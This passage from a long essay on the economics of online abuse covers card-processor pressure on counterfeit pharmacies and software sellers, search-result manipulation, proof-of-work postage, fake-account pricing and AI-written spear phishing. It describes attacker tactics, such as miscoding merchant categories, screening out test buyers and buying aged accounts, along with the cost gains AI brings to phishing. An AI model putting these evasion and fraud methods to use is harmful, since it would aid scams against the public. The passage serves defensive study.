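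For software, the failure rate doubled, but the sample was small. Six of 16 accounts had no successor, and if three of those six sellers had found a new bank, the rate would have been about the same as without a complaint. McCoy and colleagues have other evidence that the software campaign worked. In late November 2011, one program told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. Shortly afterwards, a participant on a Russian-language forum reported that all the programs selling pirated software had closed.

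The researchers think the software campaign did so well because it covered every program and quickly went after each new account, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble right away. The pharmacy complaints were less systematic, and pharmacies were a larger, more profitable business with more experience finding banks.

The data are observational, and brand owners chose their own targets. They may have preferred the most visible sellers, who could have been unusually good at finding new banks or unusually well known to wary banks. Some accounts in the comparison group may have drawn complaints that the researchers never heard about. A Latvian bank that served software sellers was also hit by a banking crisis at about the time the campaign began, which hurt those sellers for reasons unrelated to the complaints. Some sellers may also have refused orders because they had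 spotted the researchers, even though their bank accounts still worked.

The table also leaves out the cost of moving to another bank. A seller whose account was closed after a complaint was likely to lose the deposit the bank had held back. With 10% of 180 days' revenue held back, the invented pill shop above could lose $360,000. McCoy and colleagues say the loss could in many cases exceed $1 million. So some of the 69% that reappeared at another bank had probably lost large deposits.

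Whether that ruins a seller depends on its profit margin. If every account closes before the bank releases any of the deposit, the seller loses 10% of its revenue. A shop that keeps 5% of its revenue as profit would then lose money, while one that keeps 25% would still do well. This may partly explain why pharmacies withstood complaints better than software sellers, although the researchers didn't measure either group's margins.

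### Screening out the test buyers

A seller could protect its bank account by preventing brand owners from completing a purchase, because without one nobody could trace the bank. Fourteen pharmacy programs phoned customers to confirm orders. One asked for a scan of the prescription. Others blocked cards from particular issuers, which forced the researchers to work with several card companies. Some accepted only existing customers, though repeat orders made up only about 30% of sales at one group of pharmacies studied earlier. These measures all turned away real customers too, as RxPayouts found when it asked for identity documents.

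Sellers also exploited the complaint process. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, so two software sellers kept their banks by dropping only the complaining company's products. Several pharmacies replaced Viagra with sildenafil, its generic equivalent, at the risk of losing customers who didn't recognize the name.

Others hid what they were selling. Each card payment carries a code for the type of business, and in 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy payments had the right one. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes for extra scrutiny, almost half of the payments over eight months had a wrong code, such as the one for grocery stores. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. This worked for a while, but banks closed such accounts as soon as they found out, without needing a brand owner's complaint.

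Some sellers prepared for closures by keeping accounts at several banks at once, as a pharmacy program called 33Drugs did. Mailien, a larger program, generally used one bank at a time and couldn't take the researchers' orders while it was switching. Spare accounts cost money every month, so the threat of closure raised a seller's costs even when no account was closed.

A few years later, sellers could hire specialists to do all this. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes middlemen who processed card payments for counterfeit shops, screened out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators with one another. Brand owners had created the demand for this service by making accounts harder to keep. A middleman can spread the cost of screening over many shops, but each shop still has to pay for something an ordinary bank account used to provide.

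### Fake handbags in search results

A shop that depends on search engines needs a place in the results as well as a bank. In *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) studied sellers of counterfeit luxury goods. A fake of a $2,400 handbag cost about $20 to make and sold for $250. The sellers relied on groups that hacked ordinary websites and filled them with search terms. The hacked sites showed Google's software a page full of keywords but sent people who clicked on the search result to a shop selling fakes.

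For eight months from November 2013, the researchers searched Google every day for terms related to 16 brands and product types, and checked the top 100 results for each term. They found 2.7 million manipulated results, which led to 7,484 shops. They compared the pages' code and attributed more than half of those results to 52 groups, which they call campaigns. For the worst-affected products, between 31% and 42% of the top 100 results were manipulated at some point.

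The researchers also estimated sales by creating 1,408 test orders at 290 shops. Most shops number their orders in sequence, so two test orders a week apart show how many orders came in between. This overestimates sales, because shops assign the number before the customer pays, but it is useful for comparing weeks.

Google could push a manipulated result down the rankings or label it as hacked. When one large group's results dropped sharply in mid-December, orders at its shops slowed, and the shops later stopped processing them. Demotion may have caused this, but the researchers don't know whether Google demoted the pages or the group stopped promoting them. Another group had almost no results in the top ten for most of March 2014, but it had hundreds in the top 100 and its orders stayed high, so moving results off the first page wasn't enough to cut that group's orders.

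The warning labels did little. Google put them on only 2.5% of the manipulated results, partly because it labeled a hacked site's front page and not the pages underneath that led to the shops. The labels also came late, after hacked sites had appeared in the results for 13 to 32 days on average.

Brand owners could go to court to take over a shop's web address, and they did this to almost 40,000 addresses in about two and a half years. But a new address cost the seller a few dollars, and the legal process to seize one could cost the brand owner 50 to 100 times as much. Brand owners usually filed for hundreds or thousands of addresses together, presumably to spread the cost, but the shops stayed open while the list built up.

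Brand owners seized only 290 of the shops that the researchers saw in search results, or about 4%, after those shops had been in the results for roughly two months. In 187 of the 290 cases the sellers sent visitors to a new shop, typically within a week or two, and one group did it within 24 hours. Another group, which sold fake Chanel bags, had moved its visitors to a second address before the first was seized. Seizure did hurt individual shops, and orders at one fake Abercrombie shop fell immediately, but the same group's other shops carried on as before.

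Search position was a better target than web addresses because sellers couldn't buy a replacement for it. They could only try to manipulate Google again, and Google could respond without going to court. But Google struggled to find the pages quickly and completely, which is the filtering problem again. The researchers also made 16 purchases and found that only three banks, two in China and one in Korea, had handled the payments. They thought the banks might be a better place to intervene but didn't test this.

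### Small sites that depended on PayPal

The counterfeit sellers with the best access to banks were large businesses, and smaller criminals had fewer options. Some websites charge $10 to $300 a month for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working. Their customers mostly attack home internet connections and gaming servers. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) analyzed data from three of these sites and found that they had launched more than 600,000 attacks in total.

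Most such sites took credit cards through PayPal. Their own card-processing accounts would have cost about $25,000 to $50,000 each in up-front fees and capital, judging by what pharmacy sellers paid. One of the three sites averaged $2,079 a month in revenue, so an account would have cost it one to two years of revenue. A pill seller with millions of dollars in sales could easily afford one, so how hard a resource is to replace can depend on the size of the attacker.

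In 2014 the researchers watched 23 of these sites for about six weeks and then began reporting the sites' accounts to PayPal. PayPal investigated and froze accounts, along with any money in them, and searched for others on its own. Sites had typically replaced an account after about eight days, but now did so after about three. The share of sites that could take PayPal payments fell from 70–80% to around 50% within a day or two, and then mostly stayed between 10% and 30%. Seven of the 23 sites closed.

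The study had no comparison group, and the researchers had picked sites that were doing fairly well with PayPal, so some decline was likely anyway. But it would be a strange coincidence for so many sites to lose PayPal within two days of the first reports. The owners of one site that closed wrote on its front page that PayPal's freezes had forced them to pay for servers themselves.

The surviving sites adapted much as the pharmacies had. Some routed customers through an intermediate page so that PayPal couldn't see where they came from, and others made customers ask for payment details by hand. One went through 22 accounts, keeping each for less than two days on average. The effort had to continue, because PayPal could freeze only the accounts that someone had found.

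A resource that is hard for attackers to replace may still be useless to defenders if the company that supplies it won't cut the attackers off. The researchers bought attacks from 15 of these sites and found that all 15 used Cloudflare to hide their servers and shield them from rivals' attacks. The researchers reported this to Cloudflare in June 2014 and had received no answer by the time they published.

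### Payment without a bank

Cryptocurrency removes most of what made banks a bottleneck. A seller who accepts it needs no approval from a bank or a card network. Customers can't reverse a payment, so nobody withholds a deposit that the seller could lose. A brand owner who makes a test purchase can see which address received the coins, but there is no bank to report.

In the early 2010s Bitcoin helped sellers very little, because few of their customers had any. McCoy and colleagues report that software sellers who turned to Bitcoin after losing card payments had no success with it. Lizard Stresser, one of the denial-of-service sites, accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2% of the people who registered bought a subscription, compared with 15% and 23% at two sites that took PayPal. Some of the difference may have come from news coverage that drew curious people to Lizard Stresser, but 42 of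 its 225 customer support requests came from people who wanted to pay through PayPal.

Those figures describe customers from more than a decade ago, and buying cryptocurrency has become much easier since. How much that matters depends on how badly the payer wants the transaction to go through. Someone buying pills on a whim will often give up if payment is a nuisance, but a company locked out of its own files will find a way to get the coins. Pressure on banks is therefore still likely to work against shops that rely on casual customers, but it does little against ransomware.

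Criminals who collect cryptocurrency still want money they can spend, so they often swap it for ordinary currency at companies called exchanges. Many cryptocurrencies record every payment publicly, so investigators can sometimes follow the coins to an exchange and ask it to freeze them. Exchanges therefore have a role much like the one banks had in the pill trade, and defenders face the same difficulty, because an exchange that ignores these requests is as useful to a ransomware gang as Azerigazbank was to the pill sellers.

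## Charges and signals that cost a spammer more than an honest user

Defenders who freeze bank accounts or seize web addresses have to find each one first. A charge on every email or new account, in money, time or effort, doesn't require defenders to know who the spammers are. But honest users face the charge too, so it works only if it falls more heavily on abusers, relative to what each group gains.

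At one cent per email, Storm's pharmacy campaign would have cost about $3.5 million to bring in $2,732, while a cent would deter few people from writing to a friend. But it is hard to design a charge that spammers can't dodge, share or pay with something they stole.

### Costly signals

Paying a charge can also be evidence about the payer. The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a degree can help employers recognize able workers even if the courses teach nothing useful, as long as able people can earn it more easily. A *costly signal* is evidence of quality that takes an honest party less money or effort to produce than a dishonest one.

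Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search engine gives a good position to every site with enough links, and the position is worth $10,000 to any site. An honest site spends $50 on publicity for each link it gains, because some readers like its pages enough to link to them. A spammer has to pay $200 for each link to a junk page.

| Links required | Honest site's profit | Spammer's profit at $200 a link | Spammer's profit at $40 a link |
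|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $8,500 | $4,000 | $8,800 |
| 60 | $7,000 | −$2,000 | $7,600 |
| 220 | −$1,000 | −$34,000 | $1,200 |

Requiring more than 50 links but no more than 200 keeps the spammer out and the honest site in. If a link farm starts selling links for $40, as in the last column, no requirement works, because the honest site gives up before the spammer does.

More generally, say the position is worth $V_H$ to an honest site and $V_S$ to a spammer, and each link costs them $c_H$ and $c_S$. A requirement of $n$ links separates them if

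$$\frac{V_S}{c_S} < n \le \frac{V_H}{c_H}$$

A defender can therefore look for something that costs spammers more than honest users, or something that costs everyone the same but is worth less to spammers. The one-cent charge per email is the second kind, since a spammer earns far less than a cent from each message.

At 60 links, the honest site in the example also spends $3,000, which does nothing for its readers. The best requirement is the lowest one that deters spammers, and the best signals are things honest people would produce anyway.

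### Postage paid in computing time

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that senders spend computing time on each message, to deter bulk mail without making a note to a friend cost as much as a stamp. Before sending a message, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time, so each solution would work for only one message to one person. The recipient's mail program would discard the message if the solution was wrong.

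The puzzle has to be fairly hard to solve and very easy to check. Solving many at once must also take as much work per puzzle as solving one, so that bulk mailers gain no advantage. Dwork and Naor's simplest puzzle uses square roots in clock arithmetic. On a clock with 23 hours, 6 × 6 = 36 lands on 13, so 6 is a square root of 13. Checking a root takes one multiplication, but finding one on a clock whose number of hours is a prime about 300 digits long takes roughly a thousand with the best known methods. Dwork and Naor imagined puzzles that take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. At ten seconds each, one computer would need almost four months to send a million emails.

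The puzzles were meant to burden some senders less than others. Recipients could keep a list of friends and mailing lists whose messages needed no puzzle. For some of the puzzles, a central authority would also hold a secret shortcut and use it for approved bulk mail in return for a fee.

Adam Back independently proposed a simpler version, Hashcash, in 1997, and described it in full in 2002. It needs no central authority. The sender's program makes a stamp like this:

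1. It writes a line of text that contains the recipient's address, the date and a random number.
2. It runs the line through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of zeros and ones that looks random.
3. If the string starts with enough zeros, the line is a valid stamp. Otherwise the program changes the number and tries again.

The recipient's program checks a stamp by running the hash function once, then looks the stamp up in a list of those senders have already used. If a stamp needs 20 zeros, the sender's program makes about a million attempts on average, and each extra zero doubles the work. The time varies by chance, and about one stamp in seven takes more than twice the average.

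In *Hashcash* (2002), Back pointed out that an attacker could spend a year making stamps that were all valid on the same day, and that such schemes favor people with fast processors. Dwork and others later designed puzzles that depend on the speed of a computer's memory, which varies less between machines. The fastest machines still solved them about four times as quickly as the slowest.

### Why one price for everyone fails

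Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, were the first to carefully calculate how hard proof-of-work puzzles would need to be. They did this separately for spammers who buy their computers and spammers who hijack other people's.

A spammer who buys computers pays about $1 a day to run each one, and would want to earn another $1 a day from it as wages. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents an email, and Laurie and Clayton thought sellers of high-margin goods could afford that price again. At 0.1 cents, a computer has to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so spam becomes unprofitable if the puzzle for each email takes more than about 43 seconds to solve.

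Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle must be to cut spam from hijacked computers to 1% of legitimate mail. People sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so the target was 250 million spam emails a day. If spammers controlled a million hijacked computers, each could send only 250 emails a day to meet that target, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

They compared both limits with the sending records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The average computer sent about 60 emails a day, but some customers sent far more.

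| Spammer's computers | Time per email | Limit per computer per day | Honest senders over the daily limit | Honest senders over the hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 43 seconds | 2,000 | 0.62% | 5% |
| Stolen | 346 seconds | 250 | 1.56% | 13% |

The shares for bought computers allow for honest people's machines being four times slower than the spammer's. The hourly limits affect more honest people because many turn their computers on just before they write, while a spammer's machines run all day. Someone over the hourly limit could leave the computer running overnight, so most of the 13% would have their mail delayed. Those over the daily limit could not send all their mail. Some of them ran mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton would have exempted, but others were businesses.

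The second calculation limits how much spam hijacked machines can send but doesn't test whether that spam would still be profitable. Levchenko and colleagues found that criminals charged $10 per thousand hijacked machines. If each machine sent 250 emails a day and was lost after one day, a spammer would pay $40 per million emails. If the machines lasted ten days, the cost would be $4, which is about the most that Storm's pharmacy campaign could have afforded. Hard puzzles might therefore have made the least profitable spam lose money, but they would still have blocked honest senders, and more lucrative spam would have continued. According to CircleID, a website about internet policy, Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable.

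### A price that depends on reputation

Back objected that a postage scheme could charge only for first contact between strangers, which would spare most honest mail. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that he and Clayton had wanted to test the plain scheme, and that such refinements might change the numbers but would add complications. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed charging only for messages that a spam filter had flagged as suspicious.

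Debin Liu developed the fullest reply with the economist and computer scientist L. Jean Camp. Liu (2007) noted in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* that about 30% of email came from internet addresses that the company CipherTrust had not seen before, and that more than 95% of that mail was malicious. So new senders would start with hard puzzles and get easy ones after sending several legitimate emails. If a filter judged one of their emails to be spam, they would get hard puzzles again for a while.

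Liu simulated this with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest email. On average, spammers spent 349 seconds per email, close to the time Laurie and Clayton had thought necessary, and honest senders spent 52.

That is a real improvement on giving every sender the same puzzle, but 52 seconds is still longer than the 43 that Laurie and Clayton had found too long for some honest senders. It is also an average. With a 1% error rate, someone who sends 60 emails a day gets a false alarm about every other day, while someone who sends 500 gets about five a day and would spend much of the time solving hard puzzles. Liu concludes that spammers should do about ten times as much work as honest senders, but in the simulation they did less than seven times as much. Liu also took the error rates from the claims of companies that sold spam filters, and assumed that everyone would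 adopt the scheme, which never happened.

Giving easier puzzles to senders with good records also gives spammers a reason to acquire a good record. A spammer who hijacks the computer of someone who has sent honest mail for years gets the easier puzzles until the filter detects the spam.

### What a fake account costs

Websites also put a burden on people who open new accounts, usually by making them prove something. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve more easily than software, takes an honest visitor a few seconds. In 2013 and 2014, attackers could pay people to solve CAPTCHAs for $0.70 per thousand. If a puzzle takes ten seconds and an honest visitor values their time at $15 an hour, the visitor loses time worth about 4 cents, roughly 60 times the 0.07 cents the attacker pays.

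Text-message verification targets attackers better. The website sends a code to a phone number, and most honest people already have a phone, so the code costs them almost nothing. An attacker needs a number for every account, unless several accounts can share one. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes shared numbers using prices from a 2014 study of Google accounts by Kurt Thomas and colleagues.

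Sellers then charged 14 cents for a code that verified a single account. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents, but 58% of the abusive accounts used phone numbers linked to five or more accounts, so an attacker could use one card for at least five accounts and pay at most 8.4 cents for each. In the model, an honest person who needs one account buys a code. If the price of a code rises by a cent, the honest person pays a cent more and the attacker, who uses SIM cards, pays nothing extra.

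A limit of three accounts per number raises the attacker's cost for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74 and leaves the honest person's cost unchanged. Families who share a phone could still run into the limit, and the website has to notice when accounts share a number. The limit raises the attacker's price per account only to what an honest person pays, so it deters attackers only if an account is worth less to them than that.

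Whether it is depends on what accounts cost now. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of text-message verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country | Average price of one verification |
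|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Prices also differ by platform. The worldwide average for a verification was $0.08 for Meta's services, $0.10 for X or Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. WhatsApp and Telegram show other users the phone number, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram.

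The list price understates the cost of a working account because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. If both charged $0.26, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the gap comes from virtual phone numbers, which platforms have learned to block. One physical SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so its owner can recover the cost from many buyers. This is the sharing problem Maleki and colleagues describe, and a cap on one website doesn't prevent it.

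Governments can instead restrict the supply of phone numbers. In April 2025 the UK passed a law against SIM farms, which are racks of devices that hold many SIM cards. *Combatting mobile messaging scams*, from the UK regulator Ofcom, describes new rules for phone companies that will take effect alongside the ban. Russia's ban on registering accounts for other people led sellers to stop offering Russian numbers by September 2025, but sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries.

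Some charges are hard to spread across many fake accounts. He and Loh (2026), who work for the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company Grab, argue in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* that fake accounts get cheaper per account as a fraud grows, but ways of taking the money out don't get cheaper. Each merchant account or bank card needs its own identity check. Fraudsters therefore send thousands of fake customers to a few merchants, which makes those merchants stand out. In one case, a clue that was right only 16% of the time about individual users was right more than 91% of the time when Grab looked for merchants where it clustered.

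A platform can also distrust new accounts and trust them more as they age, as Liu proposed for email. Attackers respond by buying old accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found about 38,000 accounts for sale, and 30% of those sold dated from before 2020. The median asking price was $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 4,641 YouTube channels on one marketplace, with a combined 823 million subscribers and a total asking price of $160 million. That is about $195 per thousand subscribers, compared with about $17 per thousand for fake followers.

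The $298 for an established Instagram account is an asking price, which is higher than what sellers get, and it buys followers as well as age. Still, it is roughly 3,000 times the cost of verifying a new account. A history that takes years to earn costs an attacker much more than a phone number, even when the attacker can buy it. But the price deters only people who expect to earn less than $298 from the account, and the platform gets no warning when an account is sold.

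### Buying a good reputation in search

Links and site history work as costly signals in search. A useful site attracts links over the years at little extra cost, but a spammer has to arrange them. Spammers can avoid the wait by using a site that already has links. They buy *expired domains* (web addresses that the previous owners stopped paying for), pay a trusted site to host their pages, or break into other people's sites, as the counterfeit sellers that Wang and colleagues studied did.

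In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) documented this from outside Google, before its latest policies. From August 2022 to September 2023 they repeatedly searched Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results, for "best" followed by each of 7,392 kinds of product, such as headphones. Pages with affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something, made up 29% of Startpage's results and only about 2% of a large general collection of web pages. Several spam sites seemed to be older sites that had been sold or hijacked, and magazines were adding low-quality review sections, apparently because the magazines' reputation helped those pages rank well.

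Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. After some of them, spam sites disappeared within about two weeks, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell. Between updates, that number gradually rose again. By the end of the year, Google's results were somewhat better on affiliate spam, but the variety of vocabulary on the pages, a rough sign of quality, had declined. The researchers describe the effects of the updates as noticeable but mostly short-lived.

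A Google update can cost spammers money even if its effect fades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expired domain and its new content cost $3,000, and the site then earns $1,500 a month. The spammer makes $3,000 if Google demotes the site after four months, but loses $1,500 if Google demotes it after one. Demoting sites faster can therefore make spam unprofitable even if new spam sites keep appearing. Bevendorff and colleagues didn't measure what the spam sites cost or earned, so we can't tell from their data how close Google came to making them unprofitable.

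In March 2024 Google announced three new spam policies, each aimed at a different way of faking quality:

- **Scaled content abuse** means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help readers. An older rule had focused on automatically generated text. The new one applies whether people, software or both wrote the pages, because filling a site with text had become too cheap to say much about its quality.
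- **Expired domain abuse** means buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to profit from its old reputation, with content of little value. One of Google's examples was casino material on the former site of an elementary school. People may still use an old domain for a new site that serves readers.
- **Site reputation abuse** means publishing another party's pages on an established site to exploit the site's ranking. An example is an educational site that hosts reviews of payday loans.

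In May 2024 Google began enforcing its site reputation policy, which covers third-party pages published on a site to exploit its ranking. At first Google allowed these pages if the host closely supervised them, and hosts could claim to have done so. In November 2024 it revised the policy to prohibit them regardless of the host's involvement. Ordinary freelance articles and syndicated news remain acceptable.

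The policies make bought reputation less valuable, since a buyer now risks losing it soon after paying. However, all three depend on purpose, which Google has to infer from the pages. Mistakes hurt honest sites, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the site reputation policy was unfairly demoting news publishers. An older Google policy covers hacked sites, but it penalizes the victim, whose site drops out of the results while the hacker moves on to another one.

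Google reported in April 2024 that the new policies and ranking changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. It did not publish the measurements behind that figure. The drop was measured right after an update, and Bevendorff and colleagues saw drops of that kind fade.

### Puzzles for AI crawlers

Computational postage came back in 2025 as a defense against crawlers, the programs that AI companies and others use to download web pages in bulk. Crawlers were overloading small sites, and the developer Xe Iaso released Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before the page loads. When GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, installed Anubis, only 3% of 81,000 requests in about two and a half hours came with a solution. GNOME took this as a sign that nearly all the rest were bots.

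The Anubis puzzle took crawlers very little computing. By default it took about 65,000 attempts, and a solution was good for a week. In August 2025 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated that a free cloud server could solve the puzzles for all of the roughly 11,500 sites he counted in about six minutes. Some people on phones reported waiting up to two minutes for one page. Anubis worked at first because many crawlers didn't run the code on the page, but Codeberg, which hosts software projects, reported in August 2025 that crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles.

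A delay could cost an attacker more than a puzzle. Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025), in *Security Without Detection*, combine delays and puzzles with decoys to protect small connected devices, and make the puzzles easier for clients with good records. For an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts, they put the cost of computing at about $3 and the cost of waiting at $144, but their inputs give about $0.32 and $1,444. Either way, nearly all of the cost is waiting, which they value at $50 an hour, as though a person sat through every eight-second delay. An attacker with a thousand open connections would finish in under two minutes.

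### Caps, fees and smaller rewards

AI has also made research papers easier to write. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in journals, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap. *Times Higher Education* (2026) reported that submissions rose anyway in October, to a record 42,152.

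One month can't show that the cap failed, because submissions might have risen further without it. But a limit of two affects only people who would have submitted more, and a paper with several authors has several possible submitters. As with phone numbers, the limit is weak if people can easily find another name to submit under. A cap could also improve the mix of papers without reducing the total, if it mostly stops people who submit in bulk.

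Conferences can charge for submissions. The organizers of IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, set a fee of $100 per paper but waived it for papers whose authors appeared on no other submission. A student with one paper could therefore submit for free, unless a co-author had another. Groups that submit more papers pay more in total, but a company can pay $1,000 for ten papers much more easily than a poorly funded university can.

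Defenders can also reduce the reward. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had paid people since 2019 to report security flaws. Their leader, Daniel Stenberg, complained that people were sending in plausible but worthless reports, written with AI, that took volunteers time to refute. The share of reports that were real fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg had considered charging a fee refundable to honest reporters, but thought it hostile for an open project and a nuisance to run. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports.

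In the inequality above, that lowers $V_S$, what a bad report could earn. It lowers $V_H$ too, but by less if honest reporters also care about credit or about making the software safer. Researchers who look for flaws for a living may spend their time elsewhere.

### When the defender keeps the money

A charge can also give the defender a reason to tolerate abuse. In November 2025 Reuters reported, from internal documents, that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more for their ads. In one document, Meta estimated that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Meta has called that estimate rough and too inclusive.

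Meta's surcharge falls more heavily on likely scammers. Meta said it was meant to deter them, and that in tests it reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue. But a scam that earns $1.50 for every dollar it spends on ads would still make 30 cents after a 20% surcharge, down from 50, so it would keep running. The surcharge drives out only scams that earn less than $1.20 per dollar, leaving those that take the most from their victims for each ad. Meta collects more from each ad these scams buy and loses that income if it bans them. A puzzle or a phone check wastes the attacker's resources and brings the defender no income, which is inefficient but gives the defender no reason to want the attacker to stay.

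## What happens when attacks become cheap

Closing bank accounts, charging for phone numbers and demoting pages all add to an attacker's costs, but these measures deter fewer people if the rest of the attack gets cheaper. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If so, most criminals will still want profit, but their budgets may no longer limit them.

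Attackers face limits on money, skill and reach. They can lose only so much money before their first success. Few can find a flaw in software, and those few have limited working hours. Each additional target also costs money, even if only the price of sending an email.

Attackers can't always substitute one resource for another. Storm's owners had good programmers and paid almost nothing per email. A con artist who studies every victim needs little money but is limited by time. A beginner with $5,000 might not find a competent hacker willing to work for that amount. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) consider a criminal group that is short of both money and time, and for simplicity they treat the two as interchangeable. That assumption fits an established gang, which can hire people, better than it fits a beginner.

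### Personal research on every victim

Herley's targeted attacker spent an hour on each person. If that hour is valued at the US minimum wage of $7.25 and each success brings in $500, at least 1 attempt in 69 has to succeed for the attacker to break even. This limited *spear phishing*, which uses personal details to make a phishing email convincing, mostly to people with a lot to lose.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five AI models write spear-phishing emails from strangers' public Instagram posts. They put the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email. At $0.004, an attacker who makes $500 from each success breaks even on the emails if 1 in 125,000 succeeds. If the software takes $5,000 of work to set up, writing to 100,000 people costs $5,400, and writing to another 100,000 adds only $400, so spear phishing has become a scalable attack.

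The estimate is probably too low for GPT-4, the most expensive model used in the paper. At the prices the paper quotes, GPT-4's input and output for one email would cost about 1.2 cents. Even then, 1 success in about 42,000 would be enough, and newer models are cheaper.

Some frauds still earn too little to justify personal emails. Storm's pharmacy spam would have lost money if each email had cost 0.003 cents more, and personal emails cost 0.2 to 0.4 cents each, roughly 70 to 130 times that amount.

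For ethical reasons, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues didn't send any of the 17,916 emails the models wrote. They had other AI models judge each email on eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was persuasive and whether the sender seemed credible. Two people checked 150 of the emails, and the AI judges agreed with them on about 98% of the answers. The judges found 99.7% of GPT-4's emails persuasive, compared with 32.7% of a sample of real spear-phishing emails.

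The researchers also showed screenshots to 70 people, who rated how suspicious each email looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real spear-phishing emails 4.44. But the real ones came from a service that collects reported phishing, so the sample left out phishing emails that nobody recognized. The raters also didn't know the people the emails were about. The AI emails typically used only one or two details from a person's posts and made up most of the other names and places, which that person might have noticed. But a correct detail would probably be more convincing to that person than to a stranger. The study shows that cheap software can write emails that look plausible to strangers, but not how many recipients would fall for them.

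### Getting paid

A scammer has to correspond with people who reply to a scam email before they pay. In the earlier example of the Nigerian scam, the absurd email made more money than the believable one because each correspondence cost the scammer $20 of time. Researchers have built language-model systems that can hold such conversations on their own. If that cuts the cost of a correspondence to 20 cents, the believable email makes $15,800 and the absurd one $9,980. Below about $6.67 per correspondence, the believable email is more profitable and a scammer has no reason to put off skeptical people, so scam emails should get more believable and catch more victims.

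Moving the money is harder to automate. The password thief in the earlier example lost $500 after paying $1,000 for passwords and $2,000 for five money mules. If AI made the passwords free, the thief would make $500. But other thieves would also have more passwords and would compete for the same mules. If that raised the price of a mule from $400 to $500, the profit would disappear. And if there were only 1,000 mules, each good for two transfers, thieves could complete at most 2,000 thefts, however many passwords they had.

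Cheaper emails make it more important for banks to catch mules, but they have more effect on frauds that don't need mules, such as those in which victims send cryptocurrency.

AI could also increase what an attacker earns from each victim. Ransomware usually makes much the same demand of everyone, because working out what each victim would pay most to protect used to take a person's time. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million old emails from the energy company Enron for valuable information. The models found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as conventional software, with fewer false alarms. The search cost about $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional software. They calculated that the extra expense would be worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents. The price of a given level of AI ability has kept falling since that 2025 test.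 However, an attacker who finds something valuable still has to get someone to pay for it.

### Small targets lose the protection of obscurity

Carlini and colleagues use a simple model of what an attack on a piece of software is worth:

$$V = gN - F$$

An attack is profitable if the number of victims, $N$, is greater than $F/g$, where $F$ is the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it, and $g$ is the profit per victim. At $10 per victim, an exploit that costs $100,000 breaks even at 10,000 victims, while one that costs $1,000 breaks even at 100.

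Suppose a dentists' booking program has 10,000 users. To break even, the $100,000 exploit would have to succeed against every one of them, but the $1,000 exploit against only 1 in 100. Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less. Attackers therefore concentrated on popular programs even though they were the best defended.

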